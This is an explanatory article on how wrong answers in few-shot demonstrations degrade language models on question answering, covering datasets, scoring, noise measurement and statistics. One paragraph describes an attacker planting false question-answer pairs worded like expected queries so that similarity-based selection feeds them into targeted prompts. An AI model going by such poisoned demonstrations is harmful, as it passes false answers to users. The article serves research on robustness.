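# How wrong answers in few-shot demonstrations degrade language models on question answering

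## Few-shot question answering and the problem of wrong demonstrations

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software builds an answer by choosing one token at a time. A user can steer the model towards a task by putting a few completed examples of it at the start of the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. The paper distinguishes it from fine-tuning, which typically uses thousands of examples to change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples, or demonstrations, affect only the model's output for the prompt that contains them.

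*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the demonstration is the question "What is considered the smallest unit of the organ?" with the answer "Cells". The prompt then gives the user's question, "What are the smallest structural and functional units of all living organisms?", and leaves the answer blank. Because the demonstration's answer is a single noun, the model is likely to continue with a single noun too, and it may be the right one. The demonstration therefore conveys the form of the answer (one word, with no explanation), and it may also convey some content.

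K usually denotes the number of demonstrations in a prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, while Gao and colleagues used 2, 4 or 8. When K = 0, the prompt contains at most an instruction, and the result is the zero-shot score. Brown and colleagues say this setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what format the answer should take.

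In symbols, Gao and colleagues write the output as

$$y_{\text{test}} \sim P_{\text{LLM}}\big(y_{\text{test}} \mid (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K),\,x_{\text{test}}\big)$$

where each $x_i$ is the question of a demonstration, each $y_i$ is its answer, and $x_{\text{test}}$ is the test question. The sign $\sim$ stands for the decoding rule, that is, how the software picks tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding, for instance, always takes the most probable one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, spell out the probability of a whole answer of T tokens, with C for the string of demonstrations:

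$$P(y \mid C, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t})$$

C appears in every factor, so the probability of each answer token depends on the demonstrations. Gao and colleagues describe a prompt with wrong answers by replacing $y_i$ with a corrupted $\tilde{y}_i$. The rest of the formula stays the same and contains no term indicating which of the K answers deserve less trust. If the model discounts a wrong demonstration, it must rely on what it learned in training or on the rest of the prompt to do so.

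### Answering from memory and answering from a passage

How much the rest of the prompt can help depends on the kind of question answering. In reading comprehension, each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. In the full version of the organ example, a line of text above the question explains that cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. In open-domain question answering, as Gao and colleagues use the term, the prompt contains only questions and answers, so the model has to rely on what it retains from its training text. They use this format for Natural Questions and WebQuestions, two datasets of questions from web searches. For SQuAD, which draws on encyclopedia articles, and SciQ, a set of science questions, they supply the passage.

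Papers differ in how they use the term "open-domain". Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, describe open-domain question answering as a task in which the system may usually search a collection of documents, like a student in an open-book exam. They call the task "closed-book" when the model gets only the question, and Brown and colleagues use the term the same way. Gao and colleagues call their task open-domain, but it is closed-book in the older terms.

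Readers also can't tell from a dataset's name whether the model was given a passage. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of what small language models retain from their training text, used both Natural Questions and SQuAD with and without passages. A SQuAD score is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the prompt.

Wrong demonstrations could affect reading comprehension and open-domain question answering quite differently. In a reading comprehension prompt, a wrong answer sits directly below a passage that supports a different one, and the test question comes with its own passage, so the prompt itself contains evidence against the mistake. In an open-domain prompt, only the model's memory can contradict the demonstration, and the model may have memorized little that bears on obscure questions. Passages probably offer some protection, but this is a guess until someone measures the effect in both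 settings.

### The candidate pool and the selection of demonstrations

Demonstrations come from a candidate pool, an annotated dataset of question-answer pairs that is usually the training portion of a benchmark. The test questions come from a separate portion, so an experimenter can make answers in the pool wrong without changing the reference answers used for scoring. Any drop in the score then comes from the changed prompt rather than from errors in the reference answers.

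The noise ratio is the probability that a pair in the pool has had its answer replaced by a wrong one. Gao and colleagues mainly use ratios of 20%, 40% and 60%. It is easy to misread such a figure as the share of prompts affected. If the experimenter corrupts each pair independently with probability p, the chance that a prompt with K demonstrations contains at least one wrong answer is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

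For p = 20% and K = 4, 59% of prompts contain at least one wrong answer, though the average prompt has fewer than one. At p = 60%, 97% of prompts contain a wrong answer, and in about 13% all four answers are wrong. Increasing K does not change the expected share of wrong answers, but it makes prompts with no wrong answers rarer.

Something also has to choose the K pairs, and research on wrong demonstrations mostly compares three methods:

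- **Random selection** draws K pairs from the pool by chance, without repetition. Brown and colleagues evaluated GPT-3 in this way.
- **TopK selection** picks the K pairs whose questions most resemble the test question. Liu and colleagues proposed it: a sentence encoder turns every question into a vector (an embedding), with similar meanings close together, and the nearest neighbours of the test question become the demonstrations.
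- **DPP selection** weighs similarity to the test question against variety among the demonstrations. The letters stand for determinantal point process, a probability model over sets of items.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, brought the DPP method to this problem because choosing each example on its own merits can return several that are almost identical, and the duplicates teach the model nothing new. In its basic form their score for a set S of demonstrations is

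$$\sum_{i \in S} \log r_i^2 + \log \det(L_S)$$

where $r_i$ measures how relevant pair i is to the test question and $L_S$ is the table of similarities between the members of the set. The determinant shrinks towards zero as two members approach each other, so a near-duplicate drags the whole set down. Ye and colleagues also trained the encoder for the purpose. Gao and colleagues skipped that step and used the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, as they came.

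None of the three methods uses the answers to select demonstrations. Random selection does not use the questions either, while the other two methods compare them. So if an experimenter corrupts each answer in the pool independently with the same probability, all three methods put wrong answers in the prompt at the same average rate, but they may select different ones. TopK selects questions very similar to the test question, and a wrong answer to a similar question may mislead the model more than a wrong answer to a less similar one. Real mistakes probably cluster around hard or ambiguous questions instead of occurring independently, so a method that selects similar questions could include several at once.

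### Where wrong answers come from

Large sets of correct question-answer pairs are expensive, especially when the answers are free text. Gao and colleagues note that researchers therefore often have crowd workers or language models such as GPT-4 write the pairs for a new task, and that both make mistakes. A worker may accidentally enter words unrelated to the question. A worker or a model may also lack the knowledge and give a plausible but wrong answer. Gao and colleagues imitate the first kind of mistake with irrelevant noise and the second with relevant noise. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang and Song, 2024) likewise treats wrong labels as unavoidable in real-world labelling.

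When a model wrote the answers in the demonstration pool and a similar model answers the test questions, the two may make the same errors. The second model may then fail to distinguish a wrong demonstration from a correct one.

Some answers also become outdated. One of the Natural Questions items that Roberts and colleagues inspected by hand asks who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The dataset lists one name, but the officeholder changes. An annotator's answer can be correct when written and still be a wrong demonstration for someone who uses the pool a few years later.

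Anyone who can write to the pool can also plant wrong answers in it deliberately, for example through a public dataset or a log of user corrections that an application reuses as demonstrations. The noise ratio is a poor measure of this tampering because it is designed for random errors, while an attacker can choose which pairs to falsify. Against TopK selection, a handful of false pairs worded like the questions users are expected to ask could reach most of the prompts the attacker is targeting, while the noise ratio of the whole pool stayed close to zero. Gao and colleagues model only honest errors, which they attribute to "unintentional mistakes or limited knowledge". Their experiments can show how sensitive a model is to bad demonstrations, but they don't establish an upper limit on the harm an attacker could do.

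### Why the problem looked harmless

Before 2024, some published evidence suggested that wrong answers in demonstrations mattered little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones on classification and multiple-choice tasks and found that performance barely fell. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reported fairly steady accuracy on a sentiment dataset until about 60% of the labels were random. Gao and colleagues then ran similar tests on tasks where the model has to write the answer itself, and reported large drops in performance.

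The obvious explanation is that a classifier chooses from a short list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", while free question answering has no such list. Even a wrong label shows a classifier what is on the list. In their conference slides for *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao and colleagues add that the earlier studies had looked only at randomly selected demonstrations.

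But the two bodies of work differ in several other ways, so the contrast alone does not show which difference is responsible. Min and colleagues used older models and, by default, 16 demonstrations. A random label in a two-way classification is also right half the time, whereas a replaced answer to an open question is almost always wrong. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Min and colleagues also ran prompts with every label wrong. When they varied the share of correct labels, they fixed the number of wrong ones in each prompt, while Gao and colleagues set a probability for the whole pool, so the number varied from prompt to prompt.

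### What a measurement has to settle

Retention is the score with noisy demonstrations divided by the score with clean ones. It measures how much of the original performance survives, but not whether the user would have done better with no demonstrations at all. Testing that requires the same model's zero-shot score on the same questions. However, a zero-shot model may lose marks merely for wording a correct answer in a way that the scoring rejects.

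Someone who maintains a pool of demonstrations also needs to know whether performance falls steadily as the noise ratio rises or whether a model tolerates some level of noise. They need to know whether absurd answers do more harm than plausible ones, whether extra demonstrations dilute the mistakes or add to them, and whether careful selection still helps when the pool contains wrong answers. These findings would help them decide how much checking is worth the money, but Gao and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, and the results may not carry over to the model in use. If they do, the next question is whether a filter can find the bad pairs without a person rereading all of them.

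The hardest question is how the model uses a wrong demonstration. In the organ example, the correct answer to both the demonstration and the test question is "cells". A model that copied the demonstration's answer without working out its own would therefore be right on the clean prompt and wrong on the corrupted one. A fair measurement must distinguish this copying from a loss of the ability to answer the question, which would cause the same drop in accuracy.

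## Choosing the datasets and the score

A drop in accuracy can mean that the model no longer finds the right answer, or only that it words the answer in a way the scoring rule doesn't accept. Some datasets and scoring rules make these two cases easy to confuse, so it helps to know how they work before corrupting the demonstrations.

### Where the questions and answers come from

Natural Questions consists of unedited queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2025), in which Liang, Ahn and colleagues repeat some of the experiments by Gao and colleagues, includes the query "how i.met your mother who is the mother?", with the answer "Tracy McConnell". A question can have several answers, a yes/no answer or none, so most open-domain work uses a simplified version of the dataset. According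 to Roberts and colleagues, this version ignores questions with answers longer than five tokens, uses only the first answer for training when there are several, and accepts any annotator's answer when scoring.

WebQuestions also contains questions that people asked Google, but its answers come from Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and organisations. The answers are usually names of Freebase entries, which can fit the questions badly. Among the supposedly clean examples that Liang and colleagues print, the answer to "where are the nfl redskins from?" is "Washington Redskins", and the answer to a question about the Oregon Ducks' 2012 football schedule is "University of Oregon".

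For SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write up to five questions on each. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a stretch of its text. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), a survey of 60 datasets, contrasts this method with using search queries, which people wrote without a passage in front of them. About a fifth of SQuAD's answers are dates or other numbers, and a third are names. Many of the rest are phrases such as "property damage", and people can disagree about where a phrase should begin and end.

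SciQ consists of 13,679 science exam questions. To build it, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*) showed each crowd worker three paragraphs drawn from 28 textbooks. The worker chose one and wrote a question with an answer of at most three words, and another worker added three wrong options. Gao and colleagues use the questions without the options.

They downloaded all four datasets from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The table compares each dataset's standard size with the size they used.

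| Dataset | Passage in the prompt | Standard training set | Standard evaluation set | Pool used | Test questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-domain version) | No | 87,925 | 3,610 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| WebQuestions | No | 3,778 | 2,032 | 1,261 | 1,213 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 87,599 | 10,570 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| SciQ | Yes | 11,679 | 1,000 | 6,059 | 581 |

The SQuAD evaluation set in the table is the development set, because the dataset's makers withheld the test answers. They also split the data by article, so no evaluation passage comes from the same article as a passage in the pool.

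Gao and colleagues report drawing 20,000 pairs at random from the training data. That explains the pool sizes for Natural Questions and SQuAD, but not for WebQuestions, where the pool holds a third of the standard training questions, or SciQ, where it holds about half. A filter probably removed the rest. If it kept only questions with a single accepted answer, for instance, the pool is not a random sample of the dataset, and someone who repeats the measurement on the full sets shouldn't expect the same scores. Liang and colleagues have the same pool sizes for WebQuestions and SciQ, which suggests that they reused the files, but they cut Natural Questions to 10,000 pairs and 500 test questions.

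A test question's nearest neighbour is likely to be less similar to it in a pool of 1,261 examples than in one of 20,000, so a difference between WebQuestions and Natural Questions under TopK selection may partly reflect pool size.

### Errors that are there before anyone adds noise

A noise ratio of 0% means only that the experimenter has added no errors. The dataset may already contain some, as Natural Questions does. *DAPR* (2023), a benchmark for finding passages in documents, examined 1,031 question-passage pairs from Natural Questions and excluded 66, about 6%, because the marked passage did not answer the question. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico, for which the dataset's reference answer is "K'iche" but should be "Mestizos".

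A higher estimate comes from *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). The paper examines 50 Natural Questions items that two search-based systems both missed, and attributes 14% of these misses to faulty annotation and 16% to ambiguous questions. The two systems both missed 54.2% of all questions. If the 50 items are typical of these misses, flawed items make up at least 16% of the dataset, though the small sample makes that figure uncertain by several percentage points.

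Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 SQuAD questions themselves, and for 6.1% they disagreed with the crowd worker's answer or thought the question had no unique answer. Sometimes the question is at fault. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) quotes a reading comprehension item that asks which "French kind" issued a declaration, presumably meaning a king.

WebQuestions and SciQ need a similar check by hand. SciQ's first training question asks what type of organism people commonly use to make cheese and yogurt, and the reference answer is "mesophilic organisms". The dataset would count "bacteria" as wrong, even though people use bacteria to make yogurt.

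These flaws affect the pool and the test set differently. One Natural Questions item with faulty annotation asks whom Brazil lost to at the 2014 World Cup. Germany and the Netherlands are both correct, but the reference list is incomplete. In the test set, a model that gives the missing answer is wrongly marked incorrect. In the pool, the item is harmless because a demonstration with either team as its answer is true. A false reference answer is harmful in both the pool and the test set.

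If a share e of the pool's answers is already false and the noise ratio is p, the true share of wrong answers is

$$1-(1-e)(1-p)$$

If 6% of the dataset's answers are already wrong (e = 6%), a nominal ratio of 20% is really about 25%, and 22% of "clean" prompts with four demonstrations contain at least one false answer. This slightly lowers the clean score, and the step from 0% to 20% adds a little less than 20 points of noise. These errors won't overturn a large effect, but they matter more for a claim that a model tolerates 5% noise, because the supposedly clean pool may contain as much.

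### Exact match, token F1 and grading by a model

*Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of open-domain question answering, divides automatic scoring into lexical matching, semantic similarity and grading by a language model. Gao and colleagues score question answering by exact match (EM), a type of lexical matching. The scoring software converts the output and the reference answers to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles. It then counts the output as correct if it is identical to one of the references. EM is the percentage of outputs counted as correct.

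Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the output and the reference as unordered collections of words. If P is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The software takes the best value over all references and averages over the questions.

Token F1 is less strict than EM but can still rank a false answer above a true one. Kamalloo and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "1995" and the model's output is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." The output is correct, but EM gives it zero because the strings differ. After normalisation, one of the output's seven words matches the reference, so P = 1/7, R = 1 and F1 = 0.25. By contrast, if the reference is "July 4, 1960", the wrong answer "July 4, 1959" gets an F1 of 0.67 because two of its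 three words match.

Even human answers often fail EM. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowd worker's SQuAD answers against the others' and got an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches concerned inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". In one SciQ passage, it takes "one sperm" to fertilise an egg, but the reference answer is "1", so a model that copies the passage's word is marked wrong unless the normalisation also converts numbers. SQuAD's evaluation questions have at least three reference answers each, which makes EM easier to satisfy there than on a dataset with one.

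This strictness would distort a comparison between clean and noisy demonstrations if it lowered one score more than the other. That can happen because wrong answers can change the form of the demonstrations as well as their truth. For the *How I Met Your Mother* question, Liang and colleagues show a clean answer of two words, "Tracy McConnell", and a corrupted one that is a whole sentence, "Barney Stinson is the mother". A model that learns to answer in sentences will fail EM even when it names the right person, so its score would fall without any loss of knowledge.

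Form alone can have a very large effect on EM. Kamalloo and colleagues ran InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on Natural Questions with no demonstrations and with 64 correct ones, and marked its answers to 301 questions by hand. With the demonstrations, EM rose 21 points, from 12.6 to 33.9, but accuracy by the human marks rose only 4 points, from 71.4% to 75.8%. Most of the apparent improvement came from shorter answers. If good demonstrations can add some 17 points to EM through form alone, bad ones that disturb the form could in principle lower it by a similar amount.

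One remedy is to have a language model grade each output, given the question and a reference answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with InstructGPT and GPT-4. InstructGPT rejected 149 of the 493 correct answers that EM had rejected, and GPT-4 rejected 137. The graders did little better than EM where the reference was wrong or the question was ambiguous, as expected when the prompt presents the reference as the answer.

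Graders can also be too lenient. When InstructGPT graded its own zero-shot answers, many of them long, it accepted 30 that human judges had rejected and that contained unsupported claims. It rated zero-shot accuracy higher than few-shot accuracy, while the human judges found the opposite. GPT-4 wrongly accepted only 9 of the same answers. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so current graders probably make fewer of these mistakes.

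The choice of score also matters more on some datasets than on others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 ranked last under lexical matching, with 50.7%, but third under human judgment, with 70.3%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the two methods ranked all five systems in the same order.

In a study of noisy demonstrations, it makes sense to report EM, since Gao's results are in EM, and also to grade the same outputs with a model. If EM falls but the graded score does not, the demonstrations have changed the form of the answers. The grader's prompt should leave out the demonstrations and the noise ratio. Someone should also mark a couple of hundred outputs by hand, half from clean prompts and half from noisy ones. Grading mistakes do little harm to the comparison if they are equally common in both halves, but a grader that is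 lenient towards long answers could hide real damage if noise makes answers longer.

### Three ways to state the damage

Let $E_0$ be the score with clean demonstrations, $E_p$ the score at noise ratio p and Z the zero-shot score. Then

- **points lost** is $E_0 - E_p$,
- **retention** is $E_p / E_0$,
- **margin over zero-shot** is $E_p - Z$.

These can disagree about which dataset suffers more. With invented numbers:

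| | Clean | Noisy | Zero-shot | Points lost | Retention | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 75% | −5 |
| Dataset B | 20 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 50% | +6 |

The score falls by more points on dataset A but by a larger proportion on dataset B. The margin on dataset A is negative, so a user would do better to delete the demonstrations there, while on dataset B they still help even with wrong answers among them.

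Measuring points lost tends to make easy datasets look fragile, since a model that scores 14 cannot lose 20 points. Retention corrects for this, and also for test questions whose references are so bad that no sensible output is ever marked correct. If these are a fixed share of the test set, they shrink $E_0$ and $E_p$ by the same factor, which makes the points lost too small but leaves retention unchanged.

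Retention also doesn't show how high the scores are. With correct, randomly selected demonstrations and 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Gao and colleagues report an EM of 56.5 on SQuAD, while Liang and colleagues report 34.7. A retention of 90% would therefore leave quite different scores in the two studies, so any write-up should give the raw scores too.

The margin over zero-shot is the measure most affected by the form of the answers. In the InstructGPT experiment, zero-shot EM was 59 points below accuracy as judged by humans. Measured by EM, even a badly corrupted pool of demonstrations could have beaten that baseline just by showing the model that answers should be short. A fair zero-shot prompt should at least tell the model to answer in a few words, and the margin is more trustworthy when a grader scores both conditions. Gao and colleagues show zero-shot performance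 on question answering only as a line in a chart, so readers have to estimate the margin by eye.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give another score. For a proportion correct q on n independent questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Gao's clean score on Natural Questions with random selection is about 14.5. With q = 0.145 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 12.3 to 16.7. The same formula gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for SQuAD at a score of 57, and 1.9 for SciQ at 68, which has only 581 questions. Using all 3,610 evaluation questions of Natural Questions would reduce its standard error from 1.1 to 0.6 points.

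Results from Kamalloo and colleagues illustrate sampling error. On all 3,610 questions, InstructGPT had an EM of 14.6 without demonstrations and 29.9 with them. On a random sample of 301, the scores were 12.6 and 33.9. With the same model and scoring rule, the apparent benefit of demonstrations was 15 points on the full set and 21 on the sample.

Gao and colleagues report a different kind of uncertainty, the spread of scores over three runs. The runs can use different demonstrations and corrupt different pairs, but they all use the same 1,000 test questions. If those questions happen to be hard for the model, all three scores are low and the spread stays small. The most extreme case is TopK selection on the clean Natural Questions pool, where the reported score is 20.25 ± 0.10 but the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.3. TopK picks the same demonstrations each time if the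 pool stays the same, so almost nothing varied between the runs.

The spread over runs is a useful measure of how much the result depends on the particular demonstrations and corruptions, but three runs give a poor estimate of it. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half to six times the one calculated from three values.

Fortunately, measuring damage doesn't require knowing either score precisely. It requires knowing the difference, and the same questions can serve for both conditions. Some questions are easy for the model with any prompt and others are hopeless. Neither kind contributes to the difference, so a comparison question by question removes most of the variation they cause. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right with clean demonstrations and wrong with noisy ones, and c the number that go the other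 way. The drop is (b − c)/n, with standard error

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 145 of 1,000 questions right with clean demonstrations and 120 with noisy ones, a drop of 2.5 points. If the scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points, and the drop could easily be chance. If they came from the same questions, and the model lost 40 of its correct answers and gained 15 new ones, the paired standard error would be 0.74 points, and the drop would be more than three times as large. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, gives the probability that 55 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 15.

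Pairing works best when the two prompts for a question contain the same demonstrations in the same order and differ only in the corrupted answers. If each question is run several times, the analyst should average its results over the runs, then take the difference between conditions and calculate the standard error across questions. Treating three runs on 1,000 questions as 3,000 independent trials would make the result look more certain than it is.

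SQuAD's development questions come from only 48 articles, and a model that does badly on one question about an article may do badly on the next. The formulas above assume independent questions, so they will usually understate the standard error here. A bootstrap over articles accounts for this. The analyst draws 48 articles at random with replacement, recalculates the drop from their questions, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

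## Making the wrong answers

A paired comparison measures how much a set of replacement answers lowers the score, but what the drop means depends on how the experimenter made the replacements. A false replacement may also be much longer than the original answer, or the wrong type of answer for the question.

### Irrelevant and relevant noise

One of Gao and colleagues' two procedures produces irrelevant noise, which is a wrong answer chosen without regard to the question. They describe how to make it in two different ways. When they define the term, they suggest using random words from a set that excludes every token of the original pair, but when they describe their experiments, they say the replacement was "the output of an input from a different generation task". Both descriptions were already in the paper's first version, from May 2024.

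The wrong answers in the printed examples look more like outputs from other tasks than random words. A demonstration that asks for a shell command has the answer "Arizona Department of Water Resources", and one that asks for a database query has "more than 900 million". Both phrases could be well-formed answers to other questions, and randomly drawn words would be very unlikely to produce either one.

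The paper does not state which task supplied the replacement answers for which dataset. This could matter a lot, because the experiments cover two code datasets as well as the four question-answering datasets. In GeoQuery the model turns a question into a database query, and in NL2Bash it writes a shell command. A question from Natural Questions could therefore have received a short noun phrase or a line of code. Anyone who reuses the noisy data should check the released code for the procedure and read about fifty corrupted pairs before describing the noise.

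For relevant noise, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write false answers related to the question. They call this the more realistic setting, but they don't describe checking that the answers were false.

Their organ example shows both kinds of wrong answer. The corrupted demonstrations replace the correct answer, "Cells", with either the irrelevant word "Earth" or the relevant word "tissues", which comes from the demonstration's own passage. The test question's passage calls the cell the basic unit of living things, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model repeated "Earth" or "tissues" after the corrupted demonstrations and answered "Cells" only after the clean one.

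This example probably makes irrelevant noise look milder than it is. "Earth" is a single noun and a common answer to science questions, so the demonstration keeps its usual form. The Natural Questions example has a larger mismatch between question and answer. It asks when the internet first became available to the public. The clean answer is "1980s", the relevant noise is "2010s", and the irrelevant noise is "Crude Oil", which isn't a date.

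In the SQuAD example, the passage and question change along with the answer. The clean demonstration is about a United Nations agency, but both noisy versions use the organ question from SciQ. The model got the test question wrong with the clean demonstration and right with the noisy one answered "tissues", but this difference can't be attributed to the false answer. The mismatch may only be a mistake in preparing the table, because the paper's text describes corrupting the answers alone. Comparing the clean and noisy prompt files line by line can rule out the same mistake in a new measurement.

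### What else irrelevant noise changes

"Crude Oil" is a false answer to a "when" question, and it is also the wrong type of answer. Other replacements may change the answer's length or format too. In reading comprehension, every correct SQuAD answer is a stretch of its passage, so clean demonstrations teach the model to copy words from the passage. Irrelevant noise breaks this pattern. "Earth" does not occur in the organ passage, while "Tissues", which is also false, does. A model that learns from demonstrations like "Earth" may stop taking its answers from the passage, and its score would then drop sharply even if no demonstration had misled it about a fact.

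The effect of format is easiest to see in the code examples. One test question asks for the height of Alabama's highest point, and the correct output is a database query. After the demonstration with "more than 900 million", the model wrote a garbled question about Alabama instead of a query. GPT-4's false demonstration contained a query that fetches city names instead of an elevation, and after it the model wrote a well-formed query with the same mistake.

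The GeoQuery scores fit this pattern. With randomly selected demonstrations and a noise ratio of 60%, relevant noise lowered the BLEU score from 28.0 to 26.3, while irrelevant noise lowered it to 14.1. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference. A false query therefore earns points for having the right form, so BLEU probably understates the harm from relevant noise. Even so, falsehood alone can't explain most of the damage from irrelevant noise on this dataset.

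Gao and colleagues suggest that relevant noise does less harm than irrelevant noise because a plausible wrong answer still helps the model recognise the task. If so, part of the damage from irrelevant noise comes from obscuring the task.

Min and colleagues tested the effects of false labels and of labels outside the expected set separately, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Replacing correct labels with random ones from the task's own list lowered scores by up to 5 points. Using random English words instead lowered them by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label from the input. On these tasks, labels from outside the expected set did more harm than false labels from inside it. Free-form question answering has no fixed list of answers, but its answers still have typical forms. Min and colleagues suggest something similar about multiple choice, where the options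 in one dataset tend to be objects such as "Bolts" or "Screws".

Format can also do great damage by itself. *Lost in the Passage* (2025), which studies a different text-generation task, put several questions and answers from the dataset into each demonstration as a list. The models copied the list format, and average BLEU fell below 3 in almost every setting. The study did not make any answer false, but the lists added content as well as changing the layout, so this is not a pure test of format.

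### Corruptions that separate the causes

An experimenter can separate these factors by corrupting the same demonstrations in several ways. The table applies five corruptions to the organ question.

| Answer in the demonstration | Example | True | Type fits the question | Copied from the passage | Usual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer in the wrong format | The smallest unit of an organ is the cell. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
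| Wrong answer of the same type | muscles | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another span from the same passage | tissues | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Answer shuffled within the dataset | gravity | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Answer from another task | `SELECT city.statename FROM city` | No | No | No | No |

Demonstrations that give the correct answer in the wrong format show how much format alone degrades performance, because every answer is still true. Exact match will penalise any output that copies the sentence form, so this condition also needs the graded score.

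For open-domain questions, a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one comes closest to isolating the effect of falsehood. For reading comprehension, another span from the passage is better, because an answer from outside it, such as "muscles", also breaks the pattern of copying from the passage. The span also needs to match the correct answer's type, or the result will mix the effect of falsehood with that of a type mismatch. Both kinds of wrong answer are easy to make on some datasets. SciQ's wrong options can serve as answers of the same type. SQuAD has several questions on most paragraphs, so the experimenter can swap their answers and get spans that people chose as answers to other questions.

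Shuffling answers only among the pairs selected for corruption tests the effect of mismatching questions and answers, because the set of answers stays the same, including their lengths and formats. If shuffling reduces accuracy more than substituting wrong answers of the same type, this suggests that the mismatch in type causes the extra loss. Answers from another task also introduce a different format, so a further loss suggests that the format matters too. The experimenter should use one donor dataset throughout and name it, since an answer from WebQuestions changes the demonstration much less than a shell command does.

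These losses need not add up. A model may ignore a line of code as an obvious mistake but follow "muscles" because it looks like a real answer. A false answer in the wrong format, such as "The smallest unit of an organ is the muscle", helps to test for this. With it, the experimenter has true and false answers in both short and long form. Write $S$ for the score, with T or F for true or false answers and s or l for short or long ones. The difference

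$$(S_{Ts}-S_{Fs})-(S_{Tl}-S_{Fl})$$

is zero if falsehood costs the same number of points in either form. The corrupted answer from Liang and colleagues about *How I Met Your Mother*, a whole sentence where the clean answer was a name, is both false and long, so on its own it can't separate the two effects.

All the conditions should corrupt the same pairs. One way to do this is to give each pair in the pool a single fixed random number between 0 and 1, and corrupt the pair whenever its number is below the noise ratio. The pairs that are wrong at 20% are then still wrong at 40%, and comparisons between two corruptions or two ratios don't depend on which questions happened to get wrong answers. It isn't necessary to run the full set of controls at every ratio. Running the six rows of the table at 40% alone takes 6,000 short outputs for 1,000 test questions.

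### Checking that the wrong answers are wrong

A replacement meant to be wrong can turn out to be correct. The risk is small for an answer taken from another task and much larger for one designed to be plausible. An answer borrowed from a similar question is likely to be of the right type, but similar questions can share an answer, as in the organ example, where the answer to both the demonstration and the test question is "cells". Flaws in the dataset add to the risk. For the Natural Questions item about whom Brazil lost to at the 2014 World Cup, a model given the reference "Germany" and asked for a different answer could easily write "Netherlands", which is also correct. Where the reference is false, as with the largest ethnic group in Mexico, a replacement may make the demonstration correct.

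To check that the replacement answers are wrong, the experimenter can first normalise each one as for exact match and compare it with every accepted answer in the original dataset, not just the one in the pool. This catches identical strings but misses synonyms, other spellings and less precise versions of the same date. A strong language model, preferably not the one that wrote the replacements, can then judge whether each remaining answer could be correct. It should be given the question and the passage but no reference answer labelled as correct, because that may lead it to mark a correct alternative as wrong. The experimenter draws a new replacement wherever the check finds a correct one. If they can't find a safe wrong answer for a question, they should remove that question-answer pair from the pool in every condition, including the clean one.

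Finally, a person should mark a random sample of the replacements, mixed with original answers, as right or wrong without knowing which are which. This gives an estimate of how many replacements are still correct and how many original answers were wrong to begin with.

Suppose the nominal noise ratio is 40% and the person finds that 30 of 200 sampled replacements are acceptable. The share of replacements that are correct, a, is then about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The share of the pool with a newly written false answer is

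$$p(1-a)=0.40\times 0.85=0.34$$

or 32% to 36% across the interval. With four demonstrations, the chance that a prompt contains none of these false answers is 19%, not the 13% that the nominal ratio implies.

If a share e of the original answers was already false, the total share of false answers is

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)e$$

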